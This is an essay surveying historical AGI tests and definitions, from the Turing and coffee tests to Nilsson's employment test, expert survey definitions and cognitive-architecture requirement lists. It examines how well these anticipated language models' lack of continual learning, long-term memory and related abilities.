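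The Loebner Prize turned the game into a competition. In *What is AGI?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser outlined roughly what a program would have to do to win the top prize of $100,000. It would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute free conversation while also interpreting sounds and images. The organisers would settle the exact rules only after a program had won the $25,000 silver prize, and none had. A smaller prize went to the best entry each year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people on all sides widely conceded that entrants designed their programs only to win this smaller prize, with no thought that their methods might lead to a machine that could pass the full test.

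Hayes, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reported complaints that the test was too concerned with behaviour and language and had no grounding in the physical world. A test that takes place in somebody's kitchen addresses the lack of physical grounding but not the concern with behaviour.

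### Coffee and college

In a 2007 interview, Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. AGI researchers turned his remark into the coffee test, which *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes in the most detail.

The robot starts outside the front door of a typical house or apartment. It must ring or knock, explain itself and wait to be invited in. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues did not set a time limit or say how many houses the robot must succeed in, so one success could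 be luck.

They were unusually open about the abilities the task requires. The robot must see, understand speech and gestures, plan, and pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. It must also behave properly if it has come to the wrong door. Nobody divides the job into problems for it, so it has to find the problems as well as solve them. They thought the robot would almost certainly need to learn from examples and practice, as a 10-year-old might from a week of making coffee in different homes. This was only a prediction about what would work, though, and a robot that arrived with all the skill it needed and learned nothing in the house would still pass.

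Goertzel's "robot college student test" takes much longer. As Muehlhauser quotes him, Goertzel would accept that an AGI exists when a robot can enrol in a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans" and get its degree. A human student needs lasting memory and continued learning to do this, because the third year of study builds on the first. But a machine that already knew the whole curriculum on its first day could attend every class and graduate without learning anything. Goertzel's wording doesn't rule this out, and the degree wouldn't show whether the machine had learned anything while studying.

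Adams and colleagues came closer to preventing this in another scenario, a virtual student in a real high school classroom. In one sample task, the machine starts with a few basic concepts, such as a number and a variable, and must learn to solve a textbook's problems using the book's techniques. Examiners assess its progress and its approach to the problems. This kind of test can detect learning because it controls what the student knows at the start, but the result now also depends on how the machine got its answers.

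A survey presented at the AGI-20 conference in 2020 covered proposed tests including the imitation game, the coffee, student and employment tests, and the Lovelace Test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists these tests and concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design, so two machines could produce the same poem and get different results because one team understood its machine better.

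### Jobs

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace Turing's. AI programs pass if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. Progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), show 22 examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, including paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counselor. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He answered by asking what else they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

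Nilsson then changed the criterion slightly, to whether people *could* automate a job, whether or not they did. His reason was that many existing jobs would probably disappear, as buggy-whip manufacturing had.

In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson also argued that, instead of special-purpose systems, people should build "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs people do. Such a system would start with a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. But his test doesn't require any of this. A company could score 100% by writing 1,500 separate programs, one for each job, even if the collection couldn't learn another job. Someone who cites only the test will therefore miss his advice about learning, which is the part of his article most relevant to language models.

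Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test and suggested making it practical by giving machines a vocational examination for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. He admitted that this was a little unfair, because probably no human could pass a long list of them. Davis, writing for the OECD, raises a bigger problem. People developed such examinations to compare humans or judge whether a human is fit for something, and the results can mislead when the candidate is a machine. For example, an examiner can assume that a person who passes a driving test will still know how to drive a few days later, but the same may not be true of a machine.

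The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes an attempt to assess AI using work tasks. The project chose 13 tasks from six occupations and asked experts to rate how well AI and robotics could perform them. Collecting the ratings required new methods because the tasks happen in unstructured real-world settings, often involve physical work and are often unfamiliar to computer scientists.

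### "Most professions" and "every task"

Researchers who surveyed experts about the future of AI needed a definition short enough for a questionnaire. Two well-known surveys used the abbreviation HLMI, for "high-level machine intelligence", which people often read as "human-level". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it in their 2012–13 survey as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues said in their 2016 survey that it would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

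In April 2018, two months before releasing the first GPT, OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The table compares these standards with Nilsson's.

| Standard | How much work | Level of performance | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test, 2005 | Jobs ordinarily done by people, scored as a fraction | Acceptable | Ability to automate is enough |
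| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | None |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | Better than human workers | Unaided and cheaper |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Highly autonomous |

At least eight of Nilsson's 22 example jobs are mainly manual, including dishwasher, hand packer and roofer's helper. A machine without a body could do at most the other 14, or 64%. If the examples are treated as a rough sample, that might be enough to meet Müller and Bostrom's standard of "most", but it would not meet the standard of "every" used by Grace and colleagues.

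The definitions also depend on which humans the machine is compared with. A typical human can't perform surgery, so a machine could be bad at surgery and still match one. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession, but they did not write that. Grace and colleagues avoided the problem by referring to human workers. They also required the machine to be cheaper, so one that did everything better than people but cost more to run would not qualify.

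OpenAI's "most" is harder to interpret, because the charter doesn't define how to measure work. It could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and a machine that replaced only the best-paid half of the workforce would account for a much larger share of wages than of hours. Making coffee at home is unpaid, so it may not count. Unlike the survey definitions, the charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", but it doesn't define that phrase either. A system that worked unsupervised for a month on a goal its owner had chosen could be called autonomous, so the phrase doesn't clearly require a machine to have goals of its own.

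Grace and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. They asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years and full automation a 50% chance within 122 years. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the two forecasts should have been close.

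### A checklist from 2020

The forecasting site Metaculus needed a definition precise enough to settle a prediction. Its question on "weakly general AI" opened in early 2020, in the transitional period, and requires one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize;
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas, questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
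- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialised programs under one name, which Nilsson's test would allow. The limits on practice exams and hours of play add a restriction on how much data goes into a skill, a concern Chollet shared. But the data limit covers only SAT exams, and other collections of mathematics problems are allowed.

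### The case for judging by behaviour

Anyone can check whether a machine has made coffee without first agreeing on what understanding is or which parts of a mind are essential. Behavioural tests also apply equally to different designs, which mattered to Turing. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including those that produced machines whose builders could not satisfactorily explain how they worked. He restricted the machines to digital computers, but argued that this excluded little, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that works in distinct steps. His 1950 test can therefore still apply to a neural network, whereas a requirement for a particular kind of memory might do no more than exclude designs its author had not imagined.

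The drawback is that a machine can meet the standard in a way nobody expected. Muehlhauser quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They considered that there might be a trick that would be to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, but they saw none coming. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a grandmaster-level program would bring machines close to ultra-intelligence. Muehlhauser's other example is Google's driverless car. In the 1960s he might have taken such a car as a sign of AGI, but Google's engineers first mapped almost every road and parking lot in detail.

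Adams and colleagues worried about a version of this they called the "big switch statement", in which a simple program recognises each task and runs the specialised program for it. They argued that the coffee test would be extremely hard to cheat, since building a robot with general learning skills was the only reasonably economical way to prepare for so many kitchens. The argument is good only as long as the alternatives cost more, which a test's author can't guarantee in advance.

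Whether a machine passes can also depend on people other than its makers. Turing's forecast is about an average interrogator, and an expert who knows the usual tricks may be much better at identifying the machine. Similarly, the results of tests based on work can depend on the labour market. Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or cook 4 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 5 reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. As long as machine time is scarce, the person should do the cooking. Foresight Institute appeals to this principle, Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, and *What will remain for people to do* also says that machines able to do every useful task more productively than people would not necessarily do them all. Employment figures are therefore a poor measure of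 what machines can do. Nilsson avoids this problem by focusing on whether jobs could be automated, but someone then has to judge how a machine would perform in jobs it doesn't have.

Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He called the objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Failing the game would therefore prove little, although passing could count in a machine's favour. Failing the coffee test would also prove little, since a person who cannot use their arms would fail it. Turing thought eyes and legs were inessential even for education, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence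 that a pupil needs only some means of communicating with a teacher.

### What a paralegal has to remember

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes every job as a bundle of tasks. A paralegal, one of Nilsson's examples, sorts documents, drafts letters, files papers with the court and tracks deadlines. An examiner could test these tasks one at a time, supplying all the relevant papers for each, and a machine might do well at every one.

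Suppose the paralegal works on a two-year lawsuit about a building's cracked foundations. In March a partner at the firm decides that an engineer's letters are confidential. In October the other side asks for all correspondence about the foundations. A paralegal who has lost track of the March decision may send the letters, so the job requires long-term memory. The court then rejects a filing because this judge wants exhibits numbered in an unusual way. The firm will forgive the mistake once but expects the next filing to be right, so the job also requires learning at work.

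Reliability is just as important. A paralegal who handles 200 deadlines a year and meets 99% of them will miss two a year on average. If the errors are independent, she has only about a 13% chance of getting through a year without missing one. A score of 99% would look excellent in a test of separate tasks, but a single missed deadline can lose a case. The paralegal also has to notice when she isn't sure whether a public holiday moves a deadline, and ask someone.

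The phrase "perform the job" covers all of this, although Nilsson's criterion doesn't mention memory, learning or error rates. Whether "every task" covers it depends on how someone divides the work into tasks. If remembering the March decision isn't on the list, a machine could complete every task on it and still be a bad paralegal. The respondents who put full automation so much later than HLMI may have had something like this in mind, but their answers don't show whether they did.

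A defender of language models could reply that human paralegals also forget things, which is why they keep files. If the firm's software records the partner's decision and the judge's preferences and adds them to the model's input when they matter, the model might do the job without any change to its parameters. By Nilsson's criterion, it would deserve full credit for that job. A critic who insists that the model itself must learn needs a different standard, one that explicitly requires the ability to learn and requires it to be in the model rather than in the surrounding software.

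## Which capabilities did earlier researchers list as necessary?

Some researchers wrote standards that explicitly require a machine to learn. They were trying to design whole minds and needed more guidance than "perform the job" gave them, so they listed the abilities a design would have to support. Most of them built cognitive architectures. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cognitive architecture as task-independent machinery that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge. His architecture, Soar, supplies fixed building blocks, and a developer adds the knowledge for a particular use, such as simulating a military pilot.

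### Newell's criteria and two report cards

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained that psychologists were absorbed in specific issues and had lost sight of the mind as a whole. In 1980 and 1990 he listed 13 criteria that a theory of the human mind should satisfy. In 2003 the psychologist John Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere condensed the two lists into 12 criteria and proposed using them as a "Newell test" for theories.

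Nine of the criteria are abilities. A theory has to explain how people can behave in almost any way a situation demands, respond in real time, act adaptively, use vast knowledge, cope with errors and surprises, combine different kinds of knowledge, use language, have a sense of self, and learn from their environment. The other three require the theory to fit what is known about child development, evolution and the brain.

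Anderson and Lebiere applied the criteria to their own theory, ACT-R, and to classical connectionism. ACT-R is a program that keeps facts in one memory and if-then rules in another. At each step, it carries out one rule that matches its current goal, what it perceives and what it has just recalled. It also learns while it runs. Facts become easier to recall the more often and more recently it has used them, and if one rule recalls a fact that the next rule uses, ACT-R can merge the two into a new rule that skips the recall. Classical connectionism explains the mind with simple neural networks, which are ancestors of today's language models.

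Anderson and Lebiere thought it made no sense to grade their own theory competitively against another, so they ranked how well each theory did on one criterion compared with how it did on the other criteria. "Better" in both columns below therefore doesn't mean that the two theories did equally well.

| Criterion | Anderson and Lebiere's question | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time operation | Can it respond as fast as people? | Worse | Best |
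| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
| Combining knowledge | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Is it ready for a language proficiency test? | Better | Worse |
| Learning | Can it produce the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities develop? | Better | Worse |

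One reason for connectionism's low grade on vast knowledge was "catastrophic interference", which psychologists had described in 1989. When a network learns something new, the changes to its connections can overwrite what it knew before. Developers of language models largely avoid this by mixing all subjects together during training and freezing the parameters afterwards. The models' lack of lasting learning, the first of the eight shortcomings, is therefore partly a result of avoiding a problem that Anderson and Lebiere had pointed out. But the low grade no longer fits, because breadth of knowledge is now one of language models' main strengths.

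Under real-time operation, they also considered how long learning takes. They wrote that it is no good being able to learn something in principle "if it takes a lifetime", and that the number of passes a network makes through its training examples bears little relation to how people learn. ACT-R had learned arithmetic and English past tenses from about as many examples as people get. Critics now make essentially the same complaint about the amount of data used to train language models.

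Anderson and Lebiere based the language grade partly on a network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1995. It predicted plausible continuations of sentence fragments such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", a small-scale version of what language models are trained to do. They counted language among connectionism's relative strengths but thought its models were "hardly ready to take the SAT".

### Requirements derived from an agent's surroundings

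In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, Laird and Wray (2010) described eight characteristics of human-level agents and the environments and tasks they face, then derived twelve requirements from them. Adams and colleagues reprinted both lists in 2012 with small changes.

In the reprinted version, the environment is complex and changing, contains other agents, and has regularities on several time scales. Tasks can be complex, diverse and new. The agent has limited computing resources, and its existence is "long-term and continual". Among the requirements that follow are:

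- a symbol system;
- the ability to use large bodies of diverse knowledge, including knowledge tied to a particular sense, beliefs that don't depend on current perception, and knowledge about its own thinking;
- both quick and extended deliberation;
- diverse kinds of learning;
- incremental, online learning, which means learning from each experience as it comes.

An agent that exists for years in a changing world needs online learning because its initial knowledge will become outdated and it can't repeatedly stop to study its whole past again. This argument depends on the agent's long-term existence, so it gives no reason for a program that answers one question and then shuts down to keep learning.

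Laird and Wray proposed the twelve requirements as a hypothesis about what is necessary for human-level intelligence, and assumed that meeting all of them would not guarantee it. They also warned that an architecture that meets some of the requirements can't necessarily be extended to meet the others. This warning applies to attempts to improve language models by adding one missing ability at a time, since a new ability might conflict with what already works.

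### A list from people who disagreed about the goal

Adams and colleagues' list came from a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. The researchers had no agreed starting point or result, so they adopted Nilsson's goal of a system that people could teach to do any job. They arranged possible tests on a map based on child development. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages, from infants' perception and movement to adolescents' abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books.

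They listed 14 areas of competence: perception, actuation (physical action), memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, modelling oneself and others, social interaction, communication, quantitative skills, and building or creating things. These contain about 70 smaller areas, from causal reasoning to smell. They called the list intuitive and said that cognitive science could not yet support a complete one. They also declined to say which competencies should come first. They noted that deep learning researchers often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and inference. Language models, which are products of deep learning, were developed in the opposite order.

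Their proposed tests clarify some of the headings. In one, a program has to learn a range of video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller, and its score depends partly on how long it takes to learn. In another, examiners ask a robot in a preschool about past events, and it should remember those that brought unusually large or small rewards much better than those from random moments. A reading test follows the school curriculum and requires the machine to question an author's purpose and look for misinformation.

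Adams and colleagues also criticised existing systems. IBM's Watson had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its makers would have had to reprogram much of it for insurance or call-centre work. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task. They also noted that Watson, "having never personally visited" Chicago's two airports, had failed a question that any American frequent flier could answer. This comes close to the current complaint about grounding, but the example is weak because the question depended on whom or what the airports were named after, which a system could learn from a guidebook.

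They also suggested a rough measure of progress. If a system did well on tests covering 50% of the competency areas in several scenarios, its creators could claim very substantial progress towards AGI, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. But a system that did well in 13 of the 14 areas would score 93%, even if the missing one was learning. The measure therefore can't settle arguments in which a critic considers one ability indispensable.

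### What an air traffic controller has to learn

Bieger and Thórisson presented *Requirements for General Intelligence* in July 2018, during the transitional period. They objected that most earlier lists rested on their authors' intuitions, and started instead with a real task, managing the flow of arriving aircraft and keeping them far enough apart. Since people already do this, they argued, any requirement for automating it must also apply to an AGI that can learn whatever a human can.

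They arrived at 19 requirements in four groups: different ways of learning, cumulative learning, flexibility and understandability. Cumulative learning includes learning several tasks, learning from very few examples, building new knowledge on old without forgetting, and "lifelong" learning that continues for as long as the system is in use. Lifelong learning may include pauses, preferably short ones, but the designers must not intervene in the cycle. A language model retrained every few months would fail this requirement mainly because its developer has to do the retraining.

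Other requirements are easier for a language model to meet. If the minimum distance between aircraft changes, an adaptable system should be able to use the new figure almost as soon as someone tells it. A language model can do this when the figure is in its input. The system must also recognise the limits of its abilities and notify a human when it has little confidence in a decision.

Bieger and Thórisson then rated eight approaches to AI and found that deep neural networks failed nearly all the requirements. The networks had to go through large datasets many times, so they could not learn online from a single example, and they forgot the first task when they learned a second. The objection about single examples soon had to be qualified, because GPT-3 could learn in context from examples in its prompt. The objection about forgetting still applies to what a network stores in its parameters,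 unless its developers take steps to prevent forgetting.

Thórisson, who helped create AERA, and Bieger judged the designs without running them, and rated AERA and Wang's NARS highest. They believed that NARS met all the requirements or could be adapted to meet them, but estimated that a graduate student would need about a year to learn the system well enough to produce a version for the project.

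Their derivation also has a gap, because three of their requirements don't follow from the fact that people can do the job. They required a system whose decisions people can read and trace, whose functions its user can switch off one by one, and whose parts are small enough to verify. These requirements are sensible for a machine in a control tower, but human controllers meet none of them in that form. Employers trust human controllers because of certification, retraining, limits on working hours and colleagues who notice mistakes.

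### The eight shortcomings in seven lists

The table below also includes three narrower works: Voss's 2007 chapter, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) by Brenden Lake and colleagues, and Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018). The grades for these three are based only on their main requirements or complaints. As before, a diagnosis also requires an explanation of what kind of system would lack the ability and why.

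| List | Lasting learning | Long-term memory | Grounding | Own goals | Learning from little data | Unfamiliar problems | Causal models, common sense | Knowing its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell, with Anderson and Lebiere (1980–2003) | Diagnosed | Named | Named | Absent | Diagnosed | Diagnosed | Absent | Named |
| Voss (2007) | Diagnosed | Absent | Named | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
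| Laird and Wray (2010) | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent | Named |
| Adams and colleagues (2012) | Named | Named | Diagnosed | Named | Absent | Diagnosed | Named | Named |
| Lake and colleagues (2017) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Diagnosed | Diagnosed | Diagnosed | Absent |
| Marcus (2018) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Diagnosed | Diagnosed | Diagnosed | Named |
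| Bieger and Thórisson (2018) | Diagnosed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Diagnosed | Named | Absent | Named |
| **Named or diagnosed** | **5 of 7** | **3 of 7** | **4 of 7** | **2 of 7** | **4 of 7** | **7 of 7** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 7** |
| **Diagnosed** | **3** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **4** | **4** | **2** | **0** |

Goertzel's 2014 survey has no row in the table because it repeats the workshop's competency areas, which he had helped draw up. It also lists some points on which AGI researchers broadly agree, including that a general system should handle situations its creators did not anticipate and transfer knowledge from one context to another. Counting those points would add an eighth list to the column on unfamiliar problems.

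Several grades are open to dispute:

- **Grounding.** Most of these lists require perception and action, but they don't claim that words are meaningless without them. Newell's "symbols" didn't need a direct connection to anything in the world. They were a means for one part of a system to reach knowledge stored in another.
- **Own goals.** Adams and colleagues included motivation and the creation of subgoals, although a subgoal can serve a goal that someone else has set. Anderson and Lebiere noted that ACT-R had no account of how its goals served biological needs, but Newell's criteria ask only for effective adaptive behaviour.
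- **Long-term memory.** Laird and Wray required beliefs that don't depend on current perception, in an agent with a long existence. Together these amount to long-term memory, but a stricter reader could call it absent, which would lower the count to two.
- **Knowing its own limits.** Anderson and Lebiere included judgments about one's own thinking under self-awareness. They reported Lynne Reder's argument that ACT-R cannot make some of these judgments because it has no conscious access to the numbers that control its recall. This is almost a diagnosis, but they left open whether she was right.

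The ability to handle unfamiliar problems is the only one on every list, as expected, since it is much of what "general" means. The lists differ on whether a system must learn from little data. The four works that include this requirement were criticising neural networks, which already needed large amounts of data. The three that omit it were mainly concerned with other kinds of system. The critics were therefore describing a fault they could already see, but they showed foresight in thinking that it was important and might persist.

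There is a stronger case that researchers anticipated the need for lasting learning independently. Voss objected to systems that learn in batches, Anderson and Lebiere objected to networks that overwrite what they have learned, and Laird and Wray argued that agents that exist for a long time need lasting learning. Even without Bieger and Thórisson's transitional paper, four of the six remaining lists include it.

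### Requirements that are now seldom disputed

The four longest lists, by Newell, by Laird and Wray, by Adams and colleagues, and by Bieger and Thórisson, also contain requirements that rarely come up in criticism of language models. All four require one system to perform many different tasks and to use limited time sensibly. The first three also require large or varied stores of knowledge. Newell, Anderson and Lebiere considered broad knowledge especially important because it distinguished people from expert systems that covered only one subject.

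Language was a less common requirement. Newell's list includes it, and Adams and colleagues required communication and proposed reading tests. Laird and Wray's twelve requirements don't list it separately, and Bieger and Thórisson mention reading mainly as a way to teach a system. Anderson and Lebiere also required a system to combine what it knows through inference, metaphor and analogy. They wanted one system to do all of this without its designers preparing it for each case, and set the standard at everyday human ability rather than the ability to make great discoveries.

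Language models have largely met some of the older requirements, such as broad knowledge and command of language, which were serious problems for the researchers who listed them. Defenders of the models therefore have a point when they say that the models have met older standards. But the same researchers often required lasting learning as well, so critics who raise it today are applying an old requirement.

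### Why the counts need caution

These researchers had a stake in the requirements they chose because they were also building systems. Newell developed his theory of the mind around Soar, which Laird still develops, and Anderson created ACT-R. Goertzel and Pennachin included a chapter on their own system, Novamente, in their 2007 book. A researcher who has spent years on a learning mechanism is likely to regard learning as essential. That doesn't make the requirement wrong, but it may be on the list because it was already in the design.

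The influence is easiest to see where a list prescribes a mechanism. Laird and Wray required a symbol system, which Soar has. Anderson and Lebiere had criticised the equivalent item in Newell's list for confusing a mechanism with what it does, and replaced it with the ability to combine knowledge. Laird and Wray's first requirement was a "fixed structure for all tasks". Adams and colleagues changed it so that a system could alter its own structure as it developed, as long as no programmer intervened. A frozen language model fits the original wording quite well, though Laird and Wray wanted the knowledge inside the fixed structure to keep growing.

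The seven rows also aren't seven independent opinions, because some researchers borrowed from others' lists. Adams and colleagues adopted Laird and Wray's requirements almost whole, so those two rows agree on lasting learning and self-knowledge largely because they repeat the same text. Laird's views appear again in the 2009 survey *Cognitive Architectures*, where Langley, Laird and Rogers published another set of capabilities. Bieger and Thórisson cited all three works.

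Long lists will also match some later complaints by luck. A list that covered half of all the abilities a critic might name would match, on average, four of any eight complaints. The list by Adams and colleagues has about 70 smaller areas, so its match with seven of the eight shortcomings is less impressive than it looks. Diagnoses are better evidence because they tie a particular weakness to a particular kind of system, though they can still be mistaken, as the Watson and airports example shows.

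### Are these requirements for intelligence or for being human?

A more basic objection is that the lists describe people. Newell's criteria were explicitly for theories of human thought, so a theory gets credit for reproducing human weaknesses. ACT-R can't remember a long list of digits read out at one per second, and Anderson and Lebiere counted this in its favour because people can't either. An AGI wouldn't need to share that limit. Anderson and Lebiere also accepted that, in some imaginary world, human abilities might appear fully formed, without childhood.

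Adams and colleagues based their map on how children develop, and their list includes taste, sympathy and musical communication. They conceded that their competencies and Laird and Wray's criteria were probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. Wang similarly argues that, for projects that copy the brain's structure or human behaviour, some biological, psychological or social details may be impossible to reproduce in a machine and also unnecessary. If a list includes smell because humans have it, its author needs a separate argument that long-term memory is there for a better reason.

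Laird and Wray's approach provides such an argument, because limited computing power and a changing world affect any agent, human or not. The objection is therefore much stronger against smell than against lasting learning. Their argument still depends on how people use the machine. A language model that translates a single letter doesn't need to remember it next year. If the same model does the paralegal's job, it needs a lasting memory, though their argument doesn't show that the memory must be inside the model.

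## Did they require continued learning, lasting memory and self-directed action?

Laird and Wray argued that a long-lived agent must keep learning, but they left open how much of the learning it must do by itself. Peter Voss was more definite in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), which was online by August 2002 and later appeared as a chapter in the 2007 book. He defined general intelligence as the skills, not tied to any particular subject, that let a system acquire knowledge about a wide range of subjects. Such a system could in principle learn anything, and it would do most of its learning without a teacher.

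### Voss's case for learning over knowledge

Voss required learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. By "autonomous" he meant that a system learns from whatever its senses take in and by exploring and experimenting. "Goal-directed" learning is selective, because the world offers far more detail than any system can process and only some of it helps with the current goal. "Adaptive" learning is cumulative, so new knowledge is combined with old, and all of it adjusts when goals or surroundings change. He wanted these adjustments to happen automatically and continuously.

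Voss ranked the ability to acquire skills above having them. A system that can learn can eventually obtain anything programmers might have loaded into it and keep it up to date, while a system stocked with knowledge can't necessarily add to it. Voss applied this to Cyc, a project whose staff had spent years entering common-sense facts into a database. He doubted that even a very large database would give a computer much general intelligence, because Cyc had no means of acquiring knowledge by itself. He also thought people gave programs too much credit, because when someone selects and formats the data before a program receives it, some of the intelligence "resides in the human, not the software". The same could be said of a language model whose developers filter its training text and pay people to write sample answers.

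Voss acknowledged that generality reduces performance on specialized tasks. He wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

In one of Voss's proposed tests, a program monitors the cameras and alarm panels of a factory. It learns what the place normally looks like by watching, and learns to recognise minor disturbances from a few samples. It must report anything else as serious. If the factory changes, or the program moves to a different building, it has to learn the new normal state by watching again. Voss admitted that other programs had done such things many times, but he thought doing them without any programming for the particular task was significant.

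Voss observed that systems which learn in batches often cannot adapt to changed conditions without retraining. He identified back-propagation as a cause. Most work on neural networks relied on this algorithm, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Voss called it one of the most powerful methods of supervised training but "not particularly amenable to incremental learning". Developers still train language models with back-propagation, so Voss had described a limitation of this kind of system, and the part of the design responsible, eighteen years before GPT-3.

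He was less specific about memory. He required a coherent way to store knowledge, but not a record of what the system had done and when. A machine could therefore meet his requirements by getting steadily better at its job, even if it couldn't recall what it had done the week before. His list of future work for his own prototype included retaining context "over extended period".

### An education and a working life

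Researchers wanted machines to learn long before Voss did, but not all of them wanted the learning to continue. Turing's child machine would learn from a teacher's rewards and punishments, and whatever came just before a punishment would become less likely to happen again. To the objection that a machine's rules can't change, he replied that learning changes only minor rules, which hold only temporarily. But he wanted to produce an adult mind that would then play the imitation game, and his paper doesn't require the machine to keep learning after its education. A company that trains a language model, tests it and then freezes it follows much the same plan.

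In the 1990s Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell used the term "lifelong learning" for a robot that faces many tasks over its lifetime and uses what it learned from earlier ones to learn later ones. Thrun's 1996 paper *Is Learning the n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning the First?* reported experiments on recognising objects in camera images. Programs that drew on earlier objects learned a new one more accurately from few examples. The aim was to get better at learning, which is a stronger condition than continuing to learn.

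Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University later built the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that ran day and night from January 2010. Each day it had to extract facts from web pages and become better at reading them. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reported that after 67 days NELL had collected over 242,000 beliefs, an estimated 74% of them correct. Its mistakes could also accumulate. The New York Times reported in 2010 that NELL had classed internet cookies as baked goods and then, because people delete both cookies and files, had put computer files in the same category. Continued learning can make a system worse if it can't recognise its own errors, and Voss says little about this problem in his chapter.

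Although Thrun and Mitchell were not defining AGI, their work is evidence that specialists already regarded continued learning as a separate problem that a single long period of training would not solve.

### Why learning one thing can erase another

Psychologists had found a good reason to train neural networks in batches. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989), it had 28 input units to encode two digits and an operation such as "+", 50 units in the middle, and 24 output units for the answer. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the problems together during training, the network learned them all.

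McCloskey and Cohen then taught the network one set of sums at a time, as a school might. It first practised only the "ones", 17 problems from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got every one right. Next it practised only the 17 "twos", such as 2 + 5, while they kept testing it on the ones. The first three rows below come from Hetherington and Seidenberg's account and the last three from Robert French's review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999).

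| Passes through the twos | Ones answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 30% |
| Up to 5 | 20% |
| About 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 0% |

French compares the result with a 1959 experiment on people. Volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs too, but gradually.

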